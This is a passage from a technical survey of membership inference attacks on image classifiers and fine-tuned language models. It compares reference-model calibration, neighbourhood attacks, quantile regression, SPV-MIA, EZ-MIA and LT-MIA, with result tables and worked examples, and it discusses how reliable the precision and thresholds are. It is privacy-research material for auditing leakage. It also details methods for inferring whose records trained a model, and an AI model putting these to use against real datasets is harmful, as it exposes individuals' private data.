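They also tested how closely a reference model with the right data has to match the target. They trained reference models on the matched corpus for different numbers of epochs and compared each model's perplexity on unseen text with the strength of the attack. The attack was strongest when the reference model's perplexity was about the same as the target's (30.0 on news and 84.7 on Twitter). Most of the improvement came when the two were very close. When they were further apart, an attack that needs no reference model and instead compares each text with slightly reworded copies did better.

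A reference model needs to have learned about as much from the right data as the target has. Banaei and colleagues' results on OLMo 2 fit this, since the model from before the last stage of training was a much worse reference than a model that had completed that stage. An attacker can check for a mismatch by comparing the two models' average loss on texts that the target cannot have trained on. The reference model is a poor match if the averages are far apart, but even if they are close, it may still be a poor match on individual records.

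### Why the wrong data does more harm than the wrong architecture

Suppose that a shipping company fine-tunes a public language model on its engineers' maintenance logs. An attacker has four logs and wants to know which ones were in the training data. With a matched reference model, fine-tuned on other logs from the same company, the attack works. With the public model as the reference, it doesn't. The losses are invented:

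| Log | Member? | Target's loss | Matched reference | Score | Public model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| B | no | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| C | no | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| D | yes | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

With the matched reference model, a threshold of 0.25 separates members from non-members. The public model was not trained on maintenance logs and predicts all four badly, so every log passes this threshold and looks like a member. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because log B, a non-member, now has the highest score.

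The score with a mismatched reference model is the sum of two differences:

score(x) = domain gap(x) + membership effect(x)

The domain gap is the mismatched reference model's loss minus the matched one's. It measures how much learning the domain from other records lowers a model's loss on this record. The membership effect is the matched reference model's loss minus the target's, which is the score the attacker wants. For log B, the domain gap is 2.6 and the membership effect is zero.

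The domain gap varies between logs, because some are full of part numbers and the company's own abbreviations, while others are nearly ordinary English. If the gap were the same for every log, it would raise all the scores by the same amount, and the attacker could correct for it by raising the threshold. But the differences between logs can easily be larger than the membership effect, and then the scores no longer reliably rank members above non-members, so adjusting the threshold is not enough.

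Real domain gaps are large. In Mattern and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's perplexity on unseen news from 56.8 to 30.0, reducing the loss per token by 0.64. An average non-member therefore scores about 0.64 when plain GPT-2 is the reference model. The equivalent figure for Twitter data is 0.86.

Chen and colleagues measured both parts on Pythia-2.8B, a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 synthetic educational texts for three epochs and used the original model as the reference. The average drop in loss per token was 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members, so about five-sixths of the members' improvement would have happened even without those texts in the training data. The tokens with the largest improvements were about as common in non-members as in members. Chen and colleagues attribute these large improvements to specialist terms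 that occur throughout the domain.

Changing the architecture usually has a smaller effect, because two designs trained on the same data mostly agree on which records are difficult. A somewhat weaker reference model may have a loss about 0.3 higher on every record, which raises all the scores but leaves their order almost unchanged. The architecture matters more when it shifts the loss by different amounts on different records, as it did in some recent experiments on language models.

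### A class that the reference models never saw

The most extreme data mismatch occurs when the attacker has no examples of the type of record in question. Auditors can face the same problem. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether an image model was trained on child sexual abuse material cannot legally collect such images to train reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale et al., 2025) studies a harmless version of this problem.

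One study tested offline LiRA on image classifiers, using 16 reference models and one variance shared by all images. It removed one class at a time from the reference models' training data and tested only images of that class. On CIFAR-100, with its classes grouped into 20 broad ones, LiRA found an average of 1.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, where random guessing would find 1%. An attack that predicts a threshold for each image without imitating the target found 3.8%.

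A reference model that has never seen a class gives its label almost zero confidence, so any ordinary confidence from the target looks like strong evidence of membership. In offline RMIA, for example, suppose a = 0.6, the value Zarifzadeh and colleagues found best for CIFAR-100. If a non-member from the missing class has a target confidence of 0.90 and an OUT average of 0, p̄(x) is 0.2 and the ratio of target confidence to p̄(x) is 4.5. For an image from a class the reference models did see, with a target confidence of 0.95 and an OUT average of 0.90, the ratio is only 1.03.

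Every image in the missing class gets the same p̄(x), so RMIA ranks those images by the target's confidence alone, as LOSS does. Thaker and colleagues found that attacks with reference models performed about as well as LOSS in this setting, and sometimes worse. RMIA often performed worse than LiRA, even though they let RMIA use population records from the missing class.

### Larger fine-tuned language models

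GPT-2 with 117 million parameters is very small by current standards, so Mattern and colleagues' numbers may not apply to the models that companies fine-tune now. Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on models of up to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning each with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, Meta's open model, with the AUC followed by the TPR at 1% FPR. XSum is a collection of news articles.

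| Reference model | Wikipedia text | AG News | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LOSS) | 0.605, 1.4% | 0.580, 1.2% | 0.594, 1.1% |
| Original LLaMA-7B | 0.709, 11.2% | 0.657, 8.7% | 0.759, 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned on data from the same domain | 0.748, 15.0% | 0.714, 11.5% | 0.809, 18.5% |

Here the original model is already a useful reference, and data from the same domain raises the TPR by another third to a half. On news, this is a bigger gain than Mattern and colleagues found from similar data. In a separate test on LLaMA-7B, Fu and colleagues found that the AUC was highest with reference data from the target's own distribution, lower with data from the same domain, and lowest with data from an unrelated domain.

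*SOFT* (2025) reports that attacks with a reference model generally did best against a fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B too, when the reference model had trained on data similar to the target's.

Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's size and design instead. The target was their fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, and the reference models were all public models not trained on the fine-tuning data. One attack, the ratio attack, compares the two models' average losses over the whole text. The other, their own WBC, slides a window of a few tokens along the text and computes the share of positions where the target's loss within the window is lower than the reference model's. The score is this share averaged over several window lengths. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR.

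| Reference model | Ratio of average losses | WBC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, the target's original model | 0.703, 3.7% | 0.833, 13.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.695, 3.7% | 0.769, 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.692, 3.4% | 0.774, 7.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.656, 2.9% | 0.692, 6.2% |
| GPT-J-6B, a different design | 0.685, 3.8% | 0.673, 4.4% |

The ratio attack hardly changes, except with the smallest reference model. WBC is much stronger with the original model but loses about half of its detections with a larger or smaller model from the same family, and two-thirds with GPT-J. Using a better language model as the reference does not help, since the 6.9-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

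Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-J adds noise to comparisons in short windows because it tokenizes text differently and has a different architecture. Averaging over the whole text smooths out this noise. An attack that uses more token-level detail can find more members, but it therefore needs a reference model that matches the target more closely.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that a reference model with the wrong architecture did more harm than one with the wrong data. Its attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the positions where the target's most probable token is wrong. At each one, it measures how much the true token's log-probability rises or falls from the reference model to the target. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the log-probability rises by 0.6 and 0.9 at two positions and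 falls by 0.5 at a third, the score is 1.5/0.5 = 3.

The target was GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on XSum, and the test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 XL | 0.895 |
| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT2, a much smaller model | 0.789 |
| GPT-2 XL with random weights | 0.591 |

Fine-tuning the reference model on unrelated text lowered the AUC by 0.031, while using DistilGPT2 lowered it by 0.106. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because none of these reference models had trained on XSum. The test therefore measures the harm from extra training on the wrong domain, not the gain from training on the right data. DistilGPT2 also has only 82 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 XL, a far bigger difference than between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. However, a reference model fine-tuned on text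 the target had generated did no better than the original model (0.891), so data closer to the target's does not always help.

The original model has a further advantage as a reference for a fine-tuned target, because the target started from its weights. The earlier formula for the noise in a calibrated score assumed that the two models' losses vary independently. If they are correlated, the variance of the difference is

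σ_tar² + σ_ref² − 2ρσ_tarσ_ref

where ρ is the correlation. With standard deviations of 0.5 and no correlation, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71. With a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.22. Two models that share their starting weights are likely to have the same peculiarities on many records, and subtraction cancels these. A model from another family has peculiarities of its own, so an attacker who uses it loses this advantage even if the model is just as good.

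The errors that EZ-MIA made with the original model as its reference also fit the domain-gap explanation. At an FPR of 10%, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. On these texts, the target's log-probability for the true token was on average 0.41 higher than the reference model's, a larger gap than the 0.30 for members. The reference model happened to predict these texts unusually badly, so they looked like members, as log B did.

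## When there is no suitable reference model

An attacker may have no data like the target's training data, or no means of training a similar model. Most alternatives still correct for a record's difficulty, but estimate it from altered copies of the record, similar records, the target's own uncertainty, text that the target generates, or the public model that the target started from. Other methods estimate how well LiRA would perform if someone ran it, rather than inferring membership.

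### Altered copies of the record

The neighbourhood attack, from Mattern and colleagues, still subtracts one loss from another, but both losses come from the target. The attacker makes many slightly altered copies of the text, known as neighbours, and computes

score(x) = average of the target's loss on the neighbours of x − the target's loss on x

Nearly identical texts should be about equally difficult for any model, so if the target model predicts one much better than its neighbours, it probably trained on that text.

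Mattern and colleagues generate the neighbours with BERT, a model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. If the original word were hidden, BERT could turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was bad", so they leave the word in place and randomly delete 70% of the numbers that represent it inside BERT. They replace one word at a time and keep the 100 most probable replacements. Testing a text takes 101 passes through the target model and no training.

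For the two sentences from the start, the invented losses might be:

| Sentence | In the training data? | Target's loss | Average loss on neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks for Sunday | no | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| The aunt's kettles | yes | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

The order is now right, but the kettles sentence scores only 0.8, compared with 1.5 when the difficulty came from a model that was not trained on it. A neighbour such as "My aunt sorts her kettles by the year each one first leaked" shares all but one word with a sentence in the target's training data, so the target predicts the neighbour too well. Fixed phrases cause the opposite error. Changing any word of "better late than never" makes it less likely under every model, so a non-member that quotes the proverb gets a high score. A reference model would reveal this error, because it would also assign a higher probability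 to the original wording.

On news summaries at an FPR of 1%, the attack found 8.29% of members, while LOSS found 3.5% and reference models fine-tuned on similar news found just under 5%. The matched reference model found more than twice as many as the attack. On Wikipedia text, the attack found only 2.3%, about a fifth of what the matched model found. Its AUC on news was 0.79, only slightly higher than those of the realistic reference models, so most of the benefit is at low FPRs.

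The attack found 2.98% of the news members with five neighbours, fewer than LOSS did, and 8.19% with 50, almost as many as with 100. Replacing two words instead of one halved the TPR to 4.09%, presumably because the neighbours were less comparable to the original.

Fu and colleagues re-ran the neighbourhood attack on LLaMA-7B and got weaker results. The attack found 2.7% to 3.4% of members at 1% FPR, while subtracting the original LLaMA-7B's loss found 8.7% to 12.2% and took two passes instead of 101. The two teams' models differ in size and training, so it is unclear why the neighbourhood attack did better than subtracting the original model's loss in one study and worse in the other. When an attacker has the original model, subtracting its loss is probably the better choice.

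### Similar records that the target has not seen

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* applies a similar method to image classifiers, for audits in which only one trained model exists and nobody can train another. The attack is offline LiRA, except that it fits the normal curve to the target's scores on many images similar to the one being tested, instead of many OUT models' scores on that image.

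The attack can take neighbours from the test set, choosing the images of the same class that most resemble the one in question. It can also make them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can produce a variation of a picture by adding noise and then removing it. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the variation may depart from the original.

The right distance is hard to choose because it differs between images and depends on whether the image is a member, which the attacker doesn't know. For one member image, variations made at a strength of 0.45 got scores like those of IN models, because the target had memorized the original and treated close variations the same way. Variations at 0.75 got scores closer to those of OUT models. Auditors who saved a copy of the target early in training can avoid this problem by scoring the variations under the early copy, which has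 not memorized much yet, and the image itself under the finished model.

The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR for generated neighbours scored under an early copy. The baseline does not calibrate by image. RelaxLoss is a training method that reduces leakage, and DP-SGD adds noise during training to give a formal privacy guarantee.

| Training | Dataset | Baseline | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
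| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary | CINIC-10 | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| RelaxLoss | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| DP-SGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

These TPRs are far above those for ordinary images because the experiment tested 500 deliberately mislabelled images, which a model can fit only by memorizing them. The results for generated neighbours are also the best of 36 combinations of generator settings, and the early copy is the one that showed the most leakage. Only an auditor who knows the members can make these choices. Neighbours come close to LiRA when the signal is strong, but when a defence weakens it, they recover less than a third of what LiRA finds, so a rough estimate of difficulty is not enough in that case.

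Quantile regression uses all available non-members instead of a few neighbours. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, train a model to predict a threshold for each record:

1. Collect records from the target's distribution that the target did not train on.
2. Query the target for its score on each of them.
3. Train a second model to predict, from a record alone, the score that only a share α of such records would exceed.
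4. Flag a new record as a member if the target's score on it is above the predicted threshold.

Training in step 3 uses the pinball loss. If the true score is s and the predicted threshold is q, the penalty is (1 − α) × (s − q) when s is above q, and α × (q − s) when s is below q. With α = 1%, a threshold that is one unit too low receives 99 times the penalty of one that is one unit too high. The average penalty is smallest when 1% of the scores lie above the threshold.

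Suppose the second model predicts a threshold of 9 for a clear photograph of an airplane and 4 for a blurred one of a cat. A target score of 6 is then evidence of membership for the cat but not for the airplane. Attack R, described earlier, also sets a threshold for each record, but it needs many models' losses on that record. Quantile regression instead estimates difficulty from a single model's scores across many records.

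The second model can be much smaller than the target, and each test takes one query to the target. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, the attack has been competitive with LiRA at low FPRs. In Thaker and colleagues' test with a missing class, the attack that did better than LiRA was also of this kind.

If the predicted thresholds are right, the average FPR is α. Bertran and colleagues also show how to make this hold within many overlapping groups of records, such as each class. This is better than a single overall average, although a record's FPR can still differ from its group's. The second model can learn only the kinds of difficulty that are visible in the record, and like offline LiRA, it doesn't estimate how much training on the record would raise the score.

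### The target's own uncertainty

ACMIA, from *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), tries to detect pretraining data using only the target model. It changes the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. At temperature τ, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one.

One version, NormAC, also normalizes each token's log-probability. It subtracts the average log-probability of tokens drawn from the model's own distribution at that position, then divides by the standard deviation of those log-probabilities. A text's score is the average of the normalized values over a selected set of its tokens.

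Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.10 at two positions, with the temperature at 1. At the first, the model gives another word the remaining 0.90. At the second, it spreads the remaining 0.90 evenly over ninety words. The loss is 2.3 at both positions, but the normalized score is −3 at the first and +3 at the second, where the true token is the most probable one despite its low probability.

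This corrects for how unpredictable a position is to the target, which is only part of sample difficulty. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a score of about 0.1, whether the target memorized it or any model would predict it easily. The target's uncertainty also results from its training, so we can't tell from it how uncertain the target would have been without the record.

Two simpler versions of ACMIA need only a service that lets the user set the temperature, while NormAC needs the probabilities of all tokens. The published AUCs use the temperature that worked best for each test. An attacker could not identify that temperature without knowing some members.

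Evidence is mixed on Min-K%++, a related score that applies the same kind of normalization to a text's least probable tokens. In Fu and colleagues' results on four fine-tuned models and three datasets, its AUC averages 0.618, compared with 0.584 for LOSS. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) found it worse than LOSS in all nine combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison.

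### Text that the target generates

A fine-tuned model's output resembles its training data, so an attacker without similar data can ask the target for some. Fu and colleagues built their attack, SPV-MIA, on this. It works as follows:

1. Take short pieces of public text, ideally from the same field as the target's training data, and let the target continue them.
2. Collect 10,000 generated texts of 128 tokens each.
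3. Fine-tune a new copy of the original pretrained model on them for four epochs. This copy is the reference model.
4. For each text in question, make ten pairs of paraphrases by replacing about 20% of its tokens.
5. Under each model, measure how much more probable the text is than its paraphrases.
6. Subtract the reference model's result from the target's.

The last two steps combine the neighbourhood attack with a reference model, which removes the problem with proverbs. If both models give the original wording a higher likelihood than its neighbours by the same amount, the difference between those amounts is zero.

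The attacker trains one reference model for each target. Testing a text then takes 42 passes, because the text and its 20 paraphrases all go through both models. The attacker also needs the target's probabilities and, if the original model's weights are secret, a fine-tuning service.

Fu and colleagues compared several kinds of reference data. Text generated by the target did almost as well as the best of the others, which was data from the target's own distribution. The prompts and the number of generated texts made little difference. Unrelated prompts lowered the AUC by at most 3.6%, 1,000 generated texts worked about as well as 10,000, and prompts of eight tokens still gave an AUC of about 0.9.

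Across all the models and datasets tested, the AUC rose from about 0.7 with the best earlier attack to about 0.9. Most of the gain comes from the reference model. On LLaMA-7B, the full attack reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95. The AUC was 0.89 to 0.92 without the paraphrases and 0.64 to 0.66 without the reference model. An attacker who wants to save queries can therefore leave out the paraphrases.

Ilić and colleagues later ran Fu and colleagues' released code on LLaMA-2-7B, a newer version of the same model, and got much weaker attack results. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR. "Original model" means subtracting the loss of the model before fine-tuning.

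| Dataset | Fu and colleagues: original model | Fu and colleagues: SPV-MIA | Ilić and colleagues: original model | Ilić and colleagues: SPV-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 0.709, 11.2% | 0.951, 64.2% | 0.623, 2.5% | 0.780, 5.4% |
| AG News | 0.657, 8.7% | 0.903, 39.5% | 0.844, 3.8% | 0.898, 15.8% |
| XSum | 0.759, 12.2% | 0.937, 42.0% | 0.799, 5.5% | 0.756, 5.3% |

On XSum, SPV-MIA did no better than the original model, which can serve as a reference without any training. The studies' results probably differ in part because Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their targets for up to ten epochs, while Ilić and colleagues used at most three. Fu and colleagues also list only 1,000 non-members per dataset, so an FPR of 1% allows ten false positives. Text generated by the target is a good substitute for private data when the target has learned a lot from that data. With lighter fine-tuning,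 the advantage is smaller and less reliable.

### The model that the target started from

Two attacks from 2026 need no newly trained reference model, although both still use a reference. EZ-MIA, by Ilić and colleagues, makes one pass through the fine-tuned target and one through the original pretrained model. It uses only the positions where the target's most probable token is wrong.

Ilić and colleagues explain why the positions that a model predicts incorrectly are informative. Training on a token pushes up its raw output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets a push 9.5 times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. Only members receive this push directly. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the true token had moved up the model's ranking at 69% of the members' error positions and 52%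 of the non-members'. At positions that the model predicted correctly, the figures were 32% and 28%.

On LLaMA-2-7B, EZ-MIA found 9.4% of members at 1% FPR on Wikipedia text, 46.7% on AG News and 17.6% on XSum. It found more than SPV-MIA on all three, using two passes instead of 42. On Wikipedia text, its AUC was slightly lower than SPV-MIA's, at 0.771 against 0.780.

The fine-tuning method mattered even more than the choice of attack. These LLaMA-2 models used LoRA. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters on XSum instead, EZ-MIA's TPR rose from 17.6% to 99.0%. For the smallest GPT-2, it rose from 1.5% to 82.6%.

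LT-MIA replaces the hand-made formula with a classifier. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows which texts they used, and so can produce labelled examples. They fine-tuned ten models on three text collections each. For every token, they recorded 154 numbers that describe the predictions of the fine-tuned model and the original model, and how the two differ. They then trained a network of under 500,000 parameters to recognize members from these numbers.

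An attacker can then apply the network to a new target without training anything. Each text takes one pass through the target and one through its original, but both must return their raw outputs for the whole vocabulary. On seven models and four datasets that the classifier had not seen, these were the averages:

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | 0.622 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
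| Difference from the original model's loss | 0.760 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 23.0% | 6.1% |
| LT-MIA | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |

More varied training examples improved the classifier. With 18,000 examples in each case, a classifier trained on one combination of model and dataset had an AUC of 0.796 on new combinations, while one trained on 30 combinations had an AUC of 0.860. LT-MIA also worked on three language models with designs very different from those in its training set, with AUCs from 0.936 to 0.972.

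The classifier has learned a form of difficulty calibration. When the researchers shuffled the numbers that compare the target with its original, the AUC fell by 0.390, whereas shuffling the numbers that describe only the target lowered it by 0.259. LT-MIA also has the usual weakness of working less well when the reference model has seen the record. Its AUC on Wikipedia text with LLaMA-2-7B was below average, at 0.781, and the researchers suspect that LLaMA-2 had already seen this text in pretraining. Neither attack helps with pretraining data, because a model trained from scratch has no earlier version that had already learned the language.

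### How much would LiRA find in this model?

A developer auditing a model may only want to know how much it leaks overall. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* predicts LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR from the target's losses on training and held-out data. For image classifiers, it relies on the link described earlier between that TPR and the share of non-members that LOSS can rule out.

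Suppose that 20% of the non-members have a higher loss than 99.9% of the members. Members and non-members come from the same distribution, so about 20% of the members would also have had such high losses if the model had not trained on them. Training must have lowered their losses. These are the members that LiRA detects, because reference models show that their losses should be high. LOSS can't separate them from easy non-members, but the method can estimate roughly how many there are from the shortage of high losses among members, without using the difficulty of each record.

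This works for image classifiers, whose non-members have a long tail of high losses. In language models, the losses of members and non-members have nearly symmetric distributions that differ by a small shift, and the AUC of LOSS predicts LiRA's success better. The developer can choose between the two measures by looking at the shape of the loss distributions.

The ICML 2026 version of *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* reports a typical error of 0.03 in its vulnerability estimates across nine image-classifier designs and four datasets, and 0.01 across five sizes of GPT-2, from 10 million to a billion parameters. A revised version with a tenth image-classifier design reports errors of 0.036 for image classifiers and 0.018 for GPT-2. On image classifiers, the method's estimates were more accurate than those from running RMIA with two reference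 models.

An error of 0.036 means 3.6 percentage points of TPR, which is small if LiRA would identify 30% of a model's members but too large to distinguish a TPR of 4% from one of 8%. The prediction is also for one attack with a particular number of reference models, so it would miss any leakage that only a better attack could find.

### Which records are most exposed?

A model's overall TPR does not show whose records account for it. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses only the trained model to rank training records by how easily LiRA would detect them.

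Their score estimates how much higher the model's loss on a record would be if it had not trained on it. They start from linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to the data. There the rise in loss is approximately

2 × e² × h / (1 − h)

e is the model's error on the record, and h is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its features are compared with the rest of the training data. With an error of 1, the estimated rise is 0.02 for a typical record with a leverage of 0.01, and 0.5 for an unusual one with a leverage of 0.2, for which the exact rise is 0.56. A record is most exposed when it is both unusual and badly predicted.

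Neural networks have no such formula, but their last layer is usually linear. Dorseuil and colleagues apply the estimate to that layer alone, treating the rest of the network as fixed. To test it, they trained 200 reference models for each task and measured how often LiRA was right about each record. The table gives the share of the 1% most exposed records that appear among the 5% with the highest scores. Choosing records at random would find 5% of the most exposed ones.

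| Task | Ranked by training loss | Ranked by the new score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Blood-cell images, pretrained vision model | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| Sentences, BERT fully fine-tuned | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| Sentences, BERT with only the last layer trained | 10.7% | 8.2% |

Scoring all records this way is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 models. It works well for images but no better than the plain loss for text. The training loss alone does fairly well, although the members that LiRA detects most easily have low losses under the target model. Their losses are probably lower than those of similar non-members but higher than those of most other members.

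An auditor could use the ranking to choose which records to examine with a full attack. Dorseuil and colleagues advise against simply deleting the most exposed records, because earlier research found that other records often become exposed in their place. The ranking describes a record's average exposure over many training runs, so a record near the top may be undetectable in the model that the developer releases.

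## How far a calibrated verdict can be trusted

A developer may use membership scores to rank training records by exposure, for instance to decide which to inspect or remove. This doesn't require a threshold, but the ranking should stay roughly the same if the developer retrains the model.

An auditor measuring how much a model leaks knows which records are members and can count the correct and false flags directly. The main risk is that the attack is too weak and misses leakage a stronger one would find.

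An outsider claiming that a model trained on a particular record can't count mistakes this way. They need to know how often the attack would flag that record in models that never trained on it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) similarly distinguishes an owner's tests before release from an attacker's claim about a real model, which the owner may dispute.

### Precision when members are rare

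Precision depends on p, the share of members among the candidates:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%. With 100,000 candidates, those rates give the following results:

| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision | Precision if the true FPR is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 50 | 98.8% | 96.6% |
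| 10% | 840 | 90 | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| 1% | 84 | 99 | 45.9% | 22.0% |

The attack is equally good in every row. With fewer members, there are fewer correct flags to set against the false ones.

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 84 here. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If 10% of candidates are members, the odds start at 1 to 9, so TPR/FPR must be at least 171 to reach that precision. If 1% are members, it must be at least 1,881.

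Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, call an attack reliable only if it reaches 95% precision when 10% of the records tested are members. At lower precision, they argue, a person identified as a member can plausibly deny being in the data. Of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset they reviewed, 16 met the requirement, though some papers did not report enough to tell.

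An attacker can raise precision with a stricter threshold. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members, which would give a precision of about 96% even if only 1% of candidates were members. But the attacker has to choose the right threshold without knowing which candidates are members.

### LiRA against models that overfit less

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested how well a strong attacker can do this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Purchase-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs. They trained 256 models for each training recipe, and each record was in the training data of 128 of them. Each model was the target once, with the other 255 as its reference models.

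One recipe copied the original LiRA experiments. Another took more steps against overfitting, such as using more kinds of altered images and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The last added transfer learning, by fine-tuning a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives online LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR, with the target's accuracy on unseen data in brackets. A dash marks an unreported combination.

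| Dataset | Original recipe | Against overfitting | With transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% (93.6%) | 2.7% (94.1%) | 0.5% (97.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% (69.3%) | 3.1% (68.2%) | 2.4% (83.6%) |
| Purchase-100 | 4.5% (94.9%) | 0.8% (93.2%) | – |
| GTSRB | 0.3% (98.7%) | – | 0.1% (98.9%) |

Reducing overfitting lowers a model's accuracy only slightly, and transfer learning raises it a lot on CIFAR-100. At an FPR of 0.001%, reducing overfitting cut the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 3.96% to 0.25%, a factor of 16. Part of that drop comes from the version of LiRA. With one variance shared by all records, the TPR after these steps was still 0.69%, so the TPR of the best attack on each recipe fell by a factor of about six.

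### Thresholds taken from reference models

Jebreel and colleagues set the thresholds for the figures above on the target's own scores, as most researchers do. On CIFAR-10, the target has about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% allows 0.25 false positives, which in practice means none. The threshold therefore lies above every non-member's score, and precision is 100% by construction.

An outsider can't do this without already knowing the members. In a second test, Jebreel and colleagues found the threshold that gave the intended FPR on each of the other 255 models, then applied the median of those thresholds to the target. These are the results of online LiRA on CIFAR-10 with an intended FPR of 0.001%, averaged over all targets:

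| Recipe | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 50% members | 10% members | 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Against overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| With transfer learning | 0.08% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The offline attack did worse. With transfer learning, its precision was 37% when 10% of the candidates were members.

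The FPR can vary widely between targets, which the average doesn't show. For the offline attack on the models trained to limit overfitting, the average was 0.262% and the standard deviation 4.138%. One target with an FPR of about 66% and 255 with FPRs near zero would produce these figures. Someone who attacks a single model can't tell whether it is the one with the high FPR.

Thresholds carried over better with shared variances. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, the attack's actual FPR averaged 0.103% on the models trained to reduce overfitting. When 1% of the samples were members, precision was still only 27%, compared with 48% for the original recipe, because the attack found fewer members.

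### Which records the attack flags

Jebreel and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, using the recipe against overfitting and changing only the random seeds. They counted a record as flagged in a run if the attack detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At an intended FPR of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 records in at least one run, but only 367 of them (7.6%) in all twelve. Adding four runs with changed settings, such as a different architecture, reduced the overlap to 2.5%.

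This measure is demanding, since a record that the attack detects in one model out of 128 is a borderline case. But stricter criteria did not help. When Jebreel and colleagues required at least five detections and no false positives in a run, 55 of 1,738 records (3.2%) appeared in all twelve runs. Hayes and colleagues had found similar instability for single texts in language models.

Rankings were steadier across runs than thresholded verdicts. Jebreel and colleagues ranked each record by the median of LiRA's log-likelihood ratio over the IN models minus the median over the OUT models. The rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.83, where 1 means the same order. In all twelve runs, 368 records ranked in the top 2.24%, almost the same number as the threshold had flagged every time. But only 2,280 records ranked in the top 2.24% in at least one run, less than half as many as the threshold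 had flagged at least once.

A small change in a record's score can change its verdict at a threshold, but it moves the record only a few places in a ranking. About 70% of the records that made the top 1% in some runs but not in others were still in the top 3% when they missed it. The ranking score also uses all 256 models, whereas one unusually confident model is enough to flag a record.

The very top of the ranking is less stable. Only 6 records were in the top 50 in all twelve runs, so a developer who wants to protect the most exposed records should select more records than seems necessary. Jebreel and colleagues also point out that variation between runs doesn't make any given model safe.

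### The loss ratio

They also propose an indicator that needs no reference models, the ratio of average loss on held-out data to average loss on training data. On CIFAR-10 with the original recipe, this ratio is 0.2272/0.0032, or 71, even though the accuracies on the two sets differ by only six percentage points. The ratio is 1.9 with the steps against overfitting and 1.4 with transfer learning.

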